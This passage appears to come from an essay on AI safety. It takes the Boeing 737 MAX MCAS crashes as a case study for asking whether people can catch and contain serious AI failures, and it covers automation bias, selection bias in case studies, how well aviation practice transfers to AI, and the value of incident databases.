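Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from and too hard to understand for anyone to learn from it. They don't estimate how likely this is. Most ordinary mistakes affect one patient or one loan applicant at a time, so the warning applies mainly to models that control important systems or write widely used code.

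The premise also depends on people catching errors before they do damage. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) concludes from MCAS that people must be able to intervene effectively in what an AI system does. The three MAX crews had cutout switches, but two still lost their aircraft. The University of York's *Accidental autonomy* argues that pilots need both knowledge and time to take over. A pharmacist checking a dose usually has more time than a pilot just after take-off, but may come to trust the model too much. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses Boeing and Airbus to show that a system's design can encourage this even in highly trained users. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that doctors should do a minimum amount of work without AI, to help them keep the skills they need to spot its mistakes.

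**The MAX is weak evidence of how often serious faults are contained, because it is a single, well-known case.** If only 1 in 20 serious faults were ever contained, a case picked at random would still have a 5% chance of being one of them. The MAX was also not picked at random. It is famous because investigators traced two crashes to one cause, and a fault that nobody traces never becomes a case study. Barkett and colleagues chose the MAX, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident for their thorough records, and they acknowledge that such cases show how organisations fail, not how often.

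Aviation is also an unusual industry to generalise from. Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, argues that the practices that make jetliners reliable transfer to other technologies much less well than people assume. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), AI is a difficult case because its capabilities change quickly and experts disagree more about what to measure than about whether an aircraft is airworthy. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reports that aviation's own certification specialists accept that their existing methods fail for AI systems, but argues that those methods could still improve the documents that set out how an AI system should behave.

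A developer can restore an earlier AI model in a day, while Boeing and the regulators took 20 months to repair and approve the MAX. But this advantage shortens a step that took only 4% of the time in the MAX case. The long delay also had little to do with difficult technology. According to an analysis in Communications of the ACM, Boeing's managers and engineers were not defeated by a complex or unpredictable new system, and their own decisions were to blame. If it took 140 days to stop a fault that engineers could understand, in an industry with mandatory crash investigations, there is little reason to assume that a less understandable fault in a less regulated industry will be stopped sooner.

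Studying more cases would be more useful than studying this one more closely. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving automated systems, lists the MCAS crashes as Incident 3. Researchers could sample its incidents and record how long each step took. The sample would still miss faults that nobody noticed, so developers would also need to publish the errors they find in their own logs, including those that hurt no one.
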